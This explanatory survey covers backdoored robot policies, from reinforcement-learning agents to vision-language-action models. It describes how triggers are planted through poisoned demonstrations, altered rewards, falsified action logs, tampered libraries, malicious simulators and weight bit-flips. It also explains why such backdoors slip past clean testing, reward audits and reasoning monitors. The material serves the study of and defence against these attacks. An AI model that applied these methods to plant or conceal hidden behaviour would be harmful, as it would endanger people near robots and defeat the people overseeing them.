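# Backdoored robot policies and what monitoring an agent's stated reasoning can catch

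## What a backdoored robot policy is

A backdoored robot policy is a control program that operates a robot normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears, and then makes the robot do something else. The program is usually a neural network, and the hidden behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trigger can be a coloured patch in the camera image, a mug on the table or a word in the instruction. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the robot's own state, such as the position of its arm. According to the same paper, a triggered arm might hit nearby objects, press too hard on fragile ones, or move unpredictably toward people.

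Some robot policies generate a few sentences of reasoning before they move. A person or a second model could read this text and stop the robot when the plan looks wrong. But the triggered behaviour may not show up in the text, in which case this safeguard would fail.

### Policies and how robots learn them

A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into its next action. For a robot arm, the observation is typically one or more camera images plus readings of the arm's own position, and the action is a small motion. After each motion, the cameras capture the changed scene and the policy runs again. One complete run on a task is called a rollout, or episode. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) stresses that errors can build on one another because each action shapes the next observation. A deviation too small to notice at one step can still spoil a task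 that takes hundreds of steps.

Engineers train such policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they define a reward, a number that scores what the robot has just done, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total over a rollout, usually giving later rewards less weight. The robot learns by trial and error, in simulation or on real hardware. In imitation learning, a human operator steers the robot through the task while software records the images and motions, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the operator's motion from the same image. According to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a description of an open-source robot-learning library from the company Hugging Face, this method needs no reward and avoids much of the risk of trial and error on a physical machine. However, the policy copies whatever the demonstrations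 contain, so an attacker can influence it by tampering with them.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the blue cup on the plate") and outputs robot motions. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function f: V × L → A, from images and text to actions. For the single arms that most studies use, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for the gripper.

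VLAs differ in how they produce these numbers. OpenVLA, an early open-source model, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts the bins one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs a whole action chunk, a short sequence of motions, in one query. The model π0 uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a smooth motion. These three models and the later π0.5 all learn from demonstrations, so *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) treats poisoned training data as a danger to all four, despite their different outputs. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tabletop tasks each.

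In their standard form, OpenVLA and π0 write nothing before they act. Other VLAs first write stated reasoning, which might name the relevant objects and the next step of the plan. In a related design, the robot's actions are chosen by a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated household robots of this type. At each step, the model writes a response and the software extracts the next action from it. A reasoning monitor is a person or model that checks stated reasoning for misbehaviour, so it has something to read only if the system writes text.

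### The definition, and why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues define a backdoored policy by a switch. Let B be a benign policy, A the attacker's policy, and k the first step at which the trigger is visible. Write oₜ for everything the policy receives at step t: the instruction, the history so far and the current image. The backdoored policy P then satisfies

P(oₜ) = B(oₜ) for t < k, and P(oₜ) = A(oₜ) for t ≥ k.

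If the trigger never appears, P is the same as B. Once it appears, the switch lasts for the rest of the rollout, so a robot that has seen the knife keeps following the attacker's plan even after the knife leaves its view. *BadVLA* (2025), which introduced one of the most studied attacks on VLAs, instead defines the backdoor separately for each input, so that each triggered image produces a wrong action. A policy that fitted this definition exactly would return to normal as soon as the trigger left its view.

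Real policies only roughly fit either definition. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two thresholds in its definition. The error rate on clean inputs must stay below one, and the rate of attacker-chosen behaviour on triggered inputs must stay above the other.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the policy behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent, no matter how many rollouts are run. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), a survey of backdoored image classifiers, requires a tampered model to score about as well as a clean one on normal test data. Robot backdoors meet this requirement. In the attack of Zhou and colleagues, the ordinary OpenVLA completed 88.4% of tasks in one LIBERO suite and the backdoored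 version completed 92.9% when no trigger was present, so a buyer comparing the two on that benchmark would have picked the backdoored one.

Clean tests can expose a poorly trained backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues left out the last stage of their training, one model wrote backdoor reasoning in 81.3% of scenarios that contained no trigger. With that stage included, the figure fell to zero. A tester who guessed the trigger would also find the backdoor quickly, but the trigger could be any object, word or arm position, or a combination of them.

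### What it is not

An adversarial image also makes a robot fail on a chosen visual cue, but the attacker does not change the model. The attacker computes a disturbance to the input that exploits a weakness the model already has, so the result depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues found that one type of adversarial patch made OpenVLA fail in every rollout, while SpatialVLA, another open model, failed in only 39%. A backdoor does not depend on an existing weakness. The attacker tampers with the model to tie the trigger to the behaviour, so the trigger can be an ordinary red mug.

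Jailbreaks and prompt injections also leave the weights unchanged. In a jailbreak, the attacker words a request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model processes during its task, and the model follows them instead of its real instructions. Ma and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from backdoors by when the attacker acts. An attacker jailbreaks a system that is already running, but plants a backdoor during training or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset), and the backdoor stays inactive until its cue appears.

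In everyday computer security, "backdoor" often means a hidden password or an open network port that lets an outsider send commands to the machine. A flaw like that in a robot's software bypasses the policy, and a software update can close it. The policy's weights stay the same unless the intruder changes them. Backdoors in the weights usually come from training, but *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that altering a small, fixed set of bits in a finished model's stored weights can install an object-triggered backdoor without retraining. Task success without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

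### Who could plant one, and what a defender sees

Guo and colleagues classify attackers by how much of the training they control. In the robot studies, the attacker with the least control only supplies data. Zhou and colleagues consider someone who posts a robot dataset online with a few doctored demonstrations in it, knowing nothing about the models that others will train on it. Robotics offers many opportunities for this. Cadene and colleagues report that by September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format. A developer might therefore rely on recordings from many strangers, though these figures are not evidence that anyone has tampered with the data.

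A training service has far more power. Customers who lack the hardware to train a large model can pay a provider to do it. *BadVLA* assumes a dishonest provider that can alter the data and the training objective, but not the model's architecture or anything that happens after delivery. A third possible attacker is the publisher of a downloadable checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a well-known model, uploads it as an ordinary improved version, and relies on its good scores to attract users.

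Many users then fine-tune the download on data from their own robot, which could remove the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) criticises *BadVLA* for assuming that the attacker has an unrealistic degree of control over this fine-tuning, and presents a backdoor designed to survive it. The criticism is fair for published checkpoints, but weaker when the training service delivers the final model and the customer runs it unchanged.

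After planting a backdoor, the attacker still needs the robot to see the trigger. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can put the trigger object in the robot's field of view. If the trigger is a common household item, the attacker might only have to wait for the robot to encounter one.

Guo and colleagues call a defence black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it can also read the weights and internal activations. A company that rents a model over a network normally has only black-box access, so it sees the motions and any reasoning the model writes. A laboratory that runs a downloaded checkpoint on its own computers has white-box access. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes white-box access for its detector. Its defender can also edit an image before the model receives it and collect a small set of clean rollouts, but has no triggered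 examples and does not know what the trigger looks like. Neither the company nor the laboratory can inspect the training data, which only the party that trained the model holds. Monitoring stated reasoning is appealing partly because it needs only black-box access.

### The measures

Suppose a laboratory runs a backdoored policy 100 times without the trigger and 100 times with it. Without the trigger, the robot completes its assigned task 95 times, so the clean success rate is 95%. With the trigger, it completes the assigned task 5 times, carries out the attacker's goal 60 times, and does neither in the other 35.

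A detector watches all 200 rollouts and flags 90 of the 100 triggered ones and 4 of the 100 clean ones, so its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 4%. These two rates aren't enough to judge how far to trust a single alarm, because that also depends on how rare the trigger is. If the trigger appears in one rollout per thousand, then 10,000 rollouts contain 10 triggered ones and 9,990 clean ones. The detector flags 9 of the triggered ones and about 400 of the clean ones, so about one alarm in 45 is real.

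Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more triggers but causes more false alarms. The AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two clean rollouts score 1 and 3 and two triggered ones score 2 and 4, the triggered rollout scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

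### Why attack success rates do not compare

The attack success rate is the share of triggered rollouts in which the backdoor has its effect, but researchers define that effect differently. Some count the rollouts in which the robot does what the attacker wanted. Others measure how much the trigger reduces task success, whatever the robot does instead.

The second approach has several versions. The simplest counts failures of the assigned task, and Li and colleagues use it for attacks that only disrupt. Fu and colleagues measure the proportional drop in success when the trigger is present, (C − T)/C, where C and T are the backdoored model's success rates without and with the trigger. They count a negative result as zero. *BadVLA* also compares the backdoored model with an untampered one, whose success rates without and with the trigger are C₀ and T₀. Its formula is (1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀), capped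 at 100%. The second factor lowers the score of an attack that damages normal performance.

In the laboratory example, suppose the untampered model succeeds in 98% of clean rollouts and 96% of rollouts with the trigger object present. The same 100 triggered rollouts then give four different results.

| What the rate measures | Who uses it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task fails | Li and colleagues, for disruptive attacks | 95% |
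| Share of clean success lost | Fu and colleagues | 94.7% |
| Success lost against an untampered model, adjusted for clean performance | *BadVLA*, Zhao and colleagues | 91.9% |
| Attacker's goal reached | Zhan and colleagues; Li and colleagues, for their own attack | 60% |

The gap is as wide in published results. Zhou and colleagues trained a backdoor meant to make the arm pick up a box with a toxic-warning label and put it on the right side of the table. The attack on OpenVLA scored an average of 99.6% under the *BadVLA* formula, but the box ended up where the attacker wanted it in 58.4% of rollouts. On π0, the box ended up there in 97.0% of rollouts.

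Counting only completed goals can understate a backdoor's strength, because the result also depends on the robot's skill. In about 37% of the triggered OpenVLA rollouts, the gripper touched the box but the arm failed to lift it or put it in the right place. The backdoor had presumably fired in most of these, but the robot lacked the skill to finish. Counting failures can overstate the backdoor's strength, because robots also fail without a trigger, a problem Li and colleagues acknowledge in their own evaluation. One of their backdoored SpatialVLA models completed only 14.3% of the tasks in the hardest LIBERO suite when no trigger was present. If every failure counted as a successful attack, the attack on that model would have an 85.7% success rate even without a trigger.

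A monitor should flag a robot that abandons its instruction and grabs the wrong box, even if the robot then drops the box and the attack scores zero. Neither count therefore measures what a monitor needs to detect.

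## How backdoors enter reinforcement-learning policies

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding the trigger to some training pictures and mislabeling them. The classifier learns to reproduce the labels, and a wrong answer on one picture does not affect the next. A reinforcement-learning policy learns from rewards instead of labels, and every action changes what the robot faces afterwards. An attacker who wants a robot to turn right when it sees a sticker must therefore make turning right look like the best choice for the whole rollout, including any collision that follows.

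A single bad action does little damage in most tasks. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defending these agents, a backdoored agent typically has to act badly for at least 7 steps in a row to fail an Atari video game. It typically takes at least 10 steps in a row in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use for walking robots and similar machines.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where it can brake or accelerate. If it brakes, it can expect future rewards worth 10. If it accelerates, it will sometimes crash, and its future rewards are worth only 4. Neither action earns anything immediately. With a discount of 0.9, rewards that start one step later count for 90% of their value, so the two actions are worth

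brake: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

accelerate: 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

The attacker wants the robot to accelerate whenever the trigger is in view, so they alter the rewards at those moments during training. The altered rewards must add more than 5.4 to the difference between accelerating and braking, through a bonus for accelerating, a penalty for braking, or both. If the task's real rewards all lie between −1 and 1, the attacker can create a difference of at most 2 without leaving that range. A bonus of 5.5 would be enough, but it would stand out to anyone who looked at the reward log.

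The gap can be much larger than this. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) describes a case in which the right action earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while the attacker's target action ends the rollout with no reward. The right action is then worth γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every task.

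Much of the research since 2019 consists of different ways to close this gap or to avoid it.

### Tampering with observations and rewards

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) presented the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. The attacker is either a dishonest training service, which can alter the observations, actions and rewards while the policy trains, or the supplier of a doctored training environment, who can alter only the observations and rewards. The trigger was a small grey patch in the corner of the screen, and the altered rewards stayed between −1 and 1.

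Across six Atari games, the backdoored policies took the attacker's chosen action 99–100% of the time when the patch was visible. In Breakout with the patch on screen, the backdoored policy lost a life after an average of 24 frames, compared with 723 for an ordinary policy.

Rewards of at most 1 were probably enough because one wrong action in these games usually reduces the agent's return only slightly, so a small bonus outweighs the loss. Rathbun and colleagues later pointed out that a Breakout player, for example, can often stand still for several frames without penalty.

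Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that fixed bonuses and penalties do not work on every task, however large the attacker makes them. Besides the long-horizon problem above, they gave an example in which the policy can reach its goal by a fast route or a slow one. The slow route gives it more chances to collect the attacker's bonus, so it learns to take that route. This worsens its normal performance, which a buyer might notice. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, tried fixed rewards on 38 backdoor designs across six tasks and found that the same reward worked for some designs and failed outright for others.

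*UNIDOOR* also identified an obstacle specific to continuous control, where the policy chooses from a range of motions instead of a few fixed actions. The policy rarely produces the attacker's target motion by chance during training, so it rarely receives the bonus. The attacker therefore has to alter the recorded actions too.

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun, Amato and Oprea built on their proof, adapts the altered rewards to each situation. After breaking into the machine that runs the training, the attacker waits for each episode to finish and uses its outcome to decide how much to alter the rewards. The attack reached 100% success in all six test environments: two Atari games, car racing, merging on a highway, steering a simulated robot car and trading bitcoin. On highway merging, the weaker version of TrojDRL reached only 57.2%. The policies backdoored by SleeperNets kept at least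 96.5% of the total reward that an untampered policy earns.

The SleeperNets paper acknowledges that the rewards altered by its attack can grow without limit. The attack changes rewards by as much as it takes to make the agent prefer the attacker's chosen action, so a defender who scans the rewards for outliers has a good chance of catching it.

### Keeping the reward log clean

The Adversarial Inception paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, reported that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards ranging from −5 to +6 in the Atari game Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. A rule that flags every reward outside the normal range would detect both attacks without flagging any genuine reward. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attacker's bonus even if nobody is looking for an attack.

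Rathbun and colleagues then repeated the attacks with all rewards kept within the normal range. On highway merging, SleeperNets scored 1.5%, down from 100% in the earlier paper.

The new attack, Q-Incept, needs the same access to the training machine but also falsifies the record of which action the policy took. In the junction example, the robot brakes and later earns rewards worth 10, but the stored record attributes those rewards to accelerating. Accelerating now appears to be worth 9, the same as braking, so a bonus of 1 is enough to make the policy prefer accelerating. The reward log looks normal. To find the tampering, a defender would have to compare the stored actions with those the robot actually took.

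Q-Incept reached 100% success in five of seven environments: four Atari games and the simulated robot car. It reached 93% on a network-defence task and 62% on highway merging, with wide variation between training runs. The researchers suspect that highway merging resists the attack partly because it has only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the policy for ignoring the trigger. Without the falsified actions, success on the network-defence task stayed below 5%.

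*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, Daze, in which the attacker publishes a robot simulator. Common simulators such as MuJoCo only receive actions and return the next state, and the customer's own code computes the reward, so the attacker can neither see nor change the rewards.

The attacker can change what happens after an action. If the policy doesn't take the target action while the trigger is present, the simulator makes the robot move at random for a while. If the policy does take it, the simulator continues as if the action had been sensible. Suppose random movement leaves the delivery robot with a future worth 2. With the trigger in view, braking is then worth 1.8 and accelerating is worth 9. The customer's code scores all of this correctly, so even a perfect audit of the reward values would find nothing wrong.

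### Triggers that belong to the scene

To put a patch in the corner of the screen, the attacker must alter the policy's input. In many settings that is impossible, but the attacker may still be able to take actions that the victim observes.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger. The victims were simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that race, block or wrestle an opponent, and the backdoor activated when the opponent stood still for a short time. The attacker is a dishonest developer who trains the whole policy and can avoid competing rewards by training it to imitate recorded matches. These include matches in which the victim plays to win and matches in which it plays to lose after seeing the trigger. The network has a form of memory, so it can keep losing after the opponent starts moving again.

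Across four contests, the trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but many of the wins it prevented became draws. In the humanoid race, 69.3% of triggered contests ended in a draw, and the victim lost less often with the trigger than without it (20.8% versus 52.2%). The untampered agents in the comparison faced only normal opponents, so part of the change might come from facing an opponent that stands still.

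Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, gave the name "in-distribution trigger" to a trigger pattern that the environment can produce by itself during a task, with nothing pasted into the image. They demonstrated one in a grid game where the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger was a short line of lava squares that formed a cross or a T with the main river of lava. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern, but walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with the pattern in view.

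In this study, the attacker supplies the training environment and its rewards. According to the study, triggers such as a T of lava squares should be harder to detect, because many detection methods look for anomalies in the input and this pattern is not one. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) gives the example of an unusual arrangement of traffic lights and lane markings. The trigger can also be a single sensor value. In *Angel or Demon* (2026), one trigger for a simulated two-legged walker is a motion sensor reading of the highest possible rotation speed.

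Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a trigger that is a relation between consecutive readings, such as a small fall followed by a larger rise, so no single reading contains it. They also limited the effect to a set number of steps, after which the policy returned to normal. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, with 97.8% accuracy on clean data. The attacker was again a training service, but the victim was a program that assigns computing jobs to machines in a data centre. The result is therefore not a measurement on robots, although a robot's sensors produce the same kind of time series.

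### Backdoors from outside the training run

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) criticised the earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker can get into a secure training system. It proposed two attacks that need no such access.

The TrojanentRL attack modifies the rollout buffer, the library code that stores the policy's experience during training. A developer who downloads the modified library can end up with a backdoored policy even if the environment and training script are clean. Retraining from scratch with the same library does not help. In six Atari games, the policy took the target action on 23% to 100% of triggered steps. Even in Space Invaders, where the share was 23%, the trigger reduced the policy's return by 78%.

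InfrectroRL alters the weights of a finished policy before the user downloads it, much as FlipVLA does for vision-language-action models. The attacker needs no training data and does not have to outweigh any rewards, so the gap in the junction example does not arise. The attack had a success rate of at least 99% in all six games.

The same study also tested TrojDRL and measured only 26.9% success on Breakout. Kiourti and colleagues had reported 99–100% on that game, and the Adversarial Inception paper reported 99.3% even with bounded rewards. Because results for the same attack on the same game can differ this much between research groups, small differences between attacks are hard to interpret.

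Some policies learn from a fixed set of recordings instead of live trial and error. An attacker can plant a backdoor in these policies by tampering with the data. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one such attack, Baffle, which adds recordings of weak agents with high rewards attached.

*When the World Lies* (2026) puts the backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change and that a controller uses for training or planning. In a useful check that many studies could copy, the paper also applies the same trigger patch to controllers built on clean world models, to measure its effect without a backdoor. In four simulated locomotion tasks, the return fell by less than 7%. In an arm-reaching task, however, success fell from 81% to 52%, although the arm showed no tendency towards the attacker's target motion. The patch alone disturbed the controller,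 so counting every failure as a success for the attacker would have wrongly attributed this drop to the backdoor.

### From games to robots

Most of these results come from games, and several come from tasks that have nothing to do with robots.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Where its authors tested it |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues | Training service or training environment | Six Atari games |
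| BackdooRL, Wang and colleagues | The whole training process | Four simulated contests with continuous control |
| In-distribution triggers, Ashcraft and Karra | Training environment and rewards | Grid game, group pursuit game |
| Temporal trigger, Yu and colleagues | Training service | Cloud job scheduling |
| SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues | Stored observations and rewards | Atari, driving, simulated robot car, trading |
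| Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Atari, driving, simulated robot car, network defence |
| TrojanentRL, Vyas and colleagues | Library code | Six Atari games |
| InfrectroRL, Vyas and colleagues | Weights of the finished policy | Six Atari games |
| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | The simulator | Atari, continuous control in MuJoCo, a real wheeled robot |

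Kiourti and colleagues did not test backdoor attacks on continuous control in 2019, but they thought such attacks would probably work. BackdooRL, UNIDOOR and Daze have since shown that they do. The Daze study included a real robot, a TurtleBot, which is a small wheeled machine popular in research. Its task was to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and the trigger made it accelerate into a collision.

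Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, give the clearest evidence that a backdoor's success in simulation does not carry over directly to a real robot. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real TurtleBot3, which steered with a camera and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. An attacker can put the patch in front of the camera but cannot control the LiDAR readings, which differ each time the robot approaches.

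Under these conditions, TrojDRL produced the target behaviour in 34.5% of trials and SleeperNets in 21.3%. The study's own attack, designed for this situation, reached 83.5%, and without the patch its policy still completed 89.1% of its runs, against 91.1% for a clean policy. TrojDRL and SleeperNets may have been at a disadvantage because both depend on altered rewards, and the study's attacker cannot change the reward function. If that restriction applied to every attack, it would explain part of the drop.

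### No reasoning to read

None of these policies writes anything before it acts. The network takes in pixels or sensor readings and outputs a button press or motor command. The trigger therefore works only through the direct path, the influence of the observation on the action that does not pass through written reasoning. Even the BackdooRL policy, which has to remember that its opponent stood still, stores this memory as a list of numbers inside the network.

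A reasoning monitor therefore has nothing to read. Asking a separate language model to explain the policy's actions would not help much, because its explanation would be a guess about the network's computation, not a part of it. Defences for these policies, such as *BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), have to work without any text from the agent.

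## How backdoors work in vision-language-action models

To backdoor a reinforcement-learning policy, an attacker has to make the wrong action earn reward. A vision-language-action model learns by copying demonstrations, so the attacker only needs demonstrations in which the trigger is present and the arm does something other than what the instruction says. Zhou and colleagues recorded some by hand. They kept the instruction to put alphabet soup in a basket, added a packet of cookies to the simulated scene, and steered the arm to the cookies instead. A model trained on these recordings alongside ordinary ones learns to fetch the soup unless cookies are present, in which case it fetches the cookies.

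An attacker can use a backdoor to make the robot fail its task, carry out a different task, or make one particular movement at the wrong moment.

### Making the task fail

*BadVLA*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes an attack meant only to make the robot fail. The attack alters the part of the model that processes images, so that adding the trigger to a picture greatly changes the model's internal representation of it. The cosine similarity between the representations with and without the trigger is 0.98 in an untampered model and 0.21 in the backdoored one (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). The part that produces the motions has trained only on normal representations, so its output makes no sense when the trigger appears.

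The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. On LIBERO, the backdoored OpenVLA models completed 93–100% of tasks without the trigger and 0–5% with it. Untampered models still completed at least 93% with the trigger in view, so the triggers themselves did little harm. In a second simulator, SimplerEnv, a backdoored SpatialVLA's success rate fell from 70% to zero with the trigger on each of three tasks. The arm typically started in the right direction and then drifted away from its target, so the start of a triggered rollout looked normal.

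Li and colleagues repeated this attack on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that predicts motions piece by piece, as OpenVLA does. With the trigger present, each model failed in 93–100% of rollouts, depending on the LIBERO suite and the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues caused similar failures by altering bits in the stored weights. Their attack success rate was 90–100% on OpenVLA-OFT and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. One motivation for their work is Rowhammer, a hardware weakness that lets an attacker flip bits in a computer's memory. In principle, an attacker could use it on a model that has already passed every check and is running on the customer's machine.

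A triggered failure can also build up from very small errors. *SilentDrift*, by Xu, Shang and colleagues, exploits the fact that a robot does not use new camera images while it executes an action chunk. Each motion starts from wherever the last one finished, so the errors add up. If a chunk contains eight motions and each goes 2 millimetres too far to the left, the hand is 16 millimetres off before the robot can use a new image to correct it, although no single motion looks unusual.

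This attack may be fragile. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tried to reproduce it on SmolVLA, a small open model, and found a success rate of zero on both of their datasets. However, they followed the original paper in using far fewer doctored recordings for this attack than for their own, so the comparison was uneven.

### Sending the robot after another goal

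Redirection is harder to achieve, because the robot has to do something competently while ignoring its instruction. The box-moving attack of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, redirected the robot in 97.0% of triggered rollouts on π0 and 58.4% on OpenVLA. Without the box, the backdoored π0 completed 87–99% of its assigned tasks, depending on the suite, and the backdoored OpenVLA completed 59–93%.

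These results also showed that poisoned data alone can be enough to implant a backdoor. *BadVLA* had tried plain data poisoning as a comparison, but the resulting model completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. Its poisoned data paired the trigger with random motions. Zhou and colleagues used complete human demonstrations of a sensible task, which is probably why their model could learn them without losing its normal skills.

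An, Luo and colleagues argue in *FlowHijack* that attacks designed for models that predict motions piece by piece cannot be applied directly to flow-matching models such as π0, and they present an attack designed for flow-matching models. Their claim may be true of attacks that interfere with the training process, but the doctored demonstrations worked on both types of model, and worked better on π0.

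Zhou and colleagues also varied the attacker's goal, using OpenVLA and the packet of cookies. When the doctored demonstrations changed both the object and its destination, the arm completed the attacker's goal in 62.3% of rollouts. When they changed only the destination, it completed the goal in 49.3% and touched nothing in another 29.6%. Difficult objects also lowered the success rate. With a knife as the trigger object, the arm completed the attacker's task in only 25.6% of rollouts and tried but failed in another 59.0%.

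BackdoorVLA, the attack that Li and colleagues added to their benchmark, uses two triggers at once: a popcorn container on the table and the word "magic" in the instruction. For each task, the researchers randomly picked another motion sequence from the benchmark as the attacker's goal. OpenVLA carried out this goal in 75.4% of triggered rollouts, SpatialVLA in 51.6% and π0-fast in 48.2%. Without the triggers, their success rates on the normal tasks were 87.6%, 61.0% and 75.5%. In the suite with the longest tasks, the average attack success rate across the three models was 28.1%.

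The gap between 97.0% on π0 and 48.2% on π0-fast probably reflects differences in the attacks' goals as well as in the models. Zhou and colleagues used the same goal for every task, whereas BackdoorVLA has to learn a separate one for each.

Li and colleagues then tested the attack on a Franka arm, a seven-jointed research robot, running π0-fast. A blue cube replaced the popcorn container. The arm reached the attacker's goal in 50% of triggered trials and completed its real task in 60% of clean ones. The backdoor may have fired in more than 50% of triggered trials, since the arm's limited skill could have kept it from reaching the attacker's goal even when the backdoor fired.

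### Taking over a single movement

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed the backdoor in *DropVLA* to control only one action, opening the gripper. The first version of the paper called the attack TabVLA, and several other studies use that name. The trigger was a red patch in the corner of the camera image. During testing, the researchers added the patch just after the arm had lifted an object off the table and counted the attack as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds.

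On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the gripper opened in time in 98.7–99.8% of rollouts, with an average delay of 7–9 milliseconds of simulated time. Without the patch, the backdoored model succeeded about 99% as often as a clean model.

An attacker can reuse this movement across manipulation tasks because most involve holding something. A backdoor that the researchers planted with one LIBERO suite also worked in 96.3% of the rollouts they counted in another suite with different goals. They counted only 134 of the 200 rollouts because the arm never lifted the object in the rest.

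The result on hardware was much weaker. The attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials with a blue cube as the trigger and π0-fast controlling a Franka arm. Li and colleagues report the same 20% for TabVLA on the same type of arm. The two papers share most of their authors and describe the same tasks, so both figures probably come from one experiment.

### Why redirection is hard to notice

A redirected robot is harder to notice than one that stalls, swings off course or drops a cup, because it smoothly picks up an object and puts it down in the wrong place. Li and colleagues took their target motions from the benchmark, so each would have been correct under some other instruction. The arm's motion alone therefore gives a monitor no sign of a problem. To detect one, the monitor needs access to the instruction, and it must identify the object in the gripper and assess whether moving that object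 there is part of the task.

It can be difficult to tell an attack from the robot's assigned task. Suppose a household robot has been told to clear the kitchen table. Picking up a knife and carrying it across the room are both part of the job. The only sign of the attack may be that the robot puts the knife on a child's chair instead of in the sink, which is too late to stop the attack.

Ordinary mistakes also make a backdoor harder to notice. With no trigger in view, the backdoored OpenVLA of Zhou and colleagues failed 41% of the tasks in the longest LIBERO suite, compared with 46% for the untampered model. An operator used to such failures might see the robot pick up the wrong object and assume it had made another mistake.

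Redirection is also the hardest attack to carry out, as seen in its low scores on long tasks. But much of that difficulty comes from the robot's limited skill. Zhou and colleagues' attack was far more successful on π0, which was also better at its normal tasks, so more capable robots may be easier to redirect.

When the backdoor forces the gripper open, anyone can see the cup fall, but the gripper opens within milliseconds, too fast for a person to step in. A monitor would have to block the command before it reached the motor.

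### What can serve as a trigger

Patches and objects are the most common triggers, but studies differ on how closely they must match the training data. *BadVLA* reports that the position of its patch made almost no difference and that a patch covering 1% of the image still had a substantial effect. In Xu and colleagues' gripper attack, moving the patch from the top-left corner to the centre cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. Both studies used OpenVLA in LIBERO. The results may differ because the gripper backdoor learned from demonstrations in which the patch was always in the same corner, while *BadVLA* changed how the model represents the whole image. If *BadVLA* trained a new backdoor for each position, the results do not conflict.

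This sensitivity matters on a real robot because the position of an object on the table shifts in the image whenever the camera moves relative to it. Xu and colleagues link their 20% result on the Franka arm to this effect. Changing the patch's appearance weakened the backdoor much less. The gripper still opened at least 99.5% of the time when the researchers changed the patch to a triangle, doubled its size or made it 80% transparent.

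Zhou and colleagues found that physical triggers had to match the training data more closely. They could train a working backdoor with a cookie packet a thousandth of the original volume, or about a tenth of the length in each direction, but with one exception, each model responded only to the packet size it was trained on. Using a plain white packet raised the attacker's success rate from 62.3% to 77.3%.

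A word in the instruction can be a stronger trigger than an object on the table. When Li and colleagues tested the two parts of their trigger separately, the word alone led to the attacker's goal in 66.7% of rollouts and the object alone in 46.2%. Using both led to it in 58.4%, so adding the object made the word less effective.

Xu and colleagues found the reverse when the attacker could alter only a few demonstrations. The patch remained reliable, but the word trigger worked only 31.2% of the time on average across three training runs. The runs varied so widely that the word must have worked almost every time in one and almost never in the other two. A model trained with both triggers came to rely on the patch. Removing the word had no effect, while removing the patch reduced the success rate to 1%. The results may differ because the word selects a whole task in one attack but has to open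 the gripper at a precise moment in the other.

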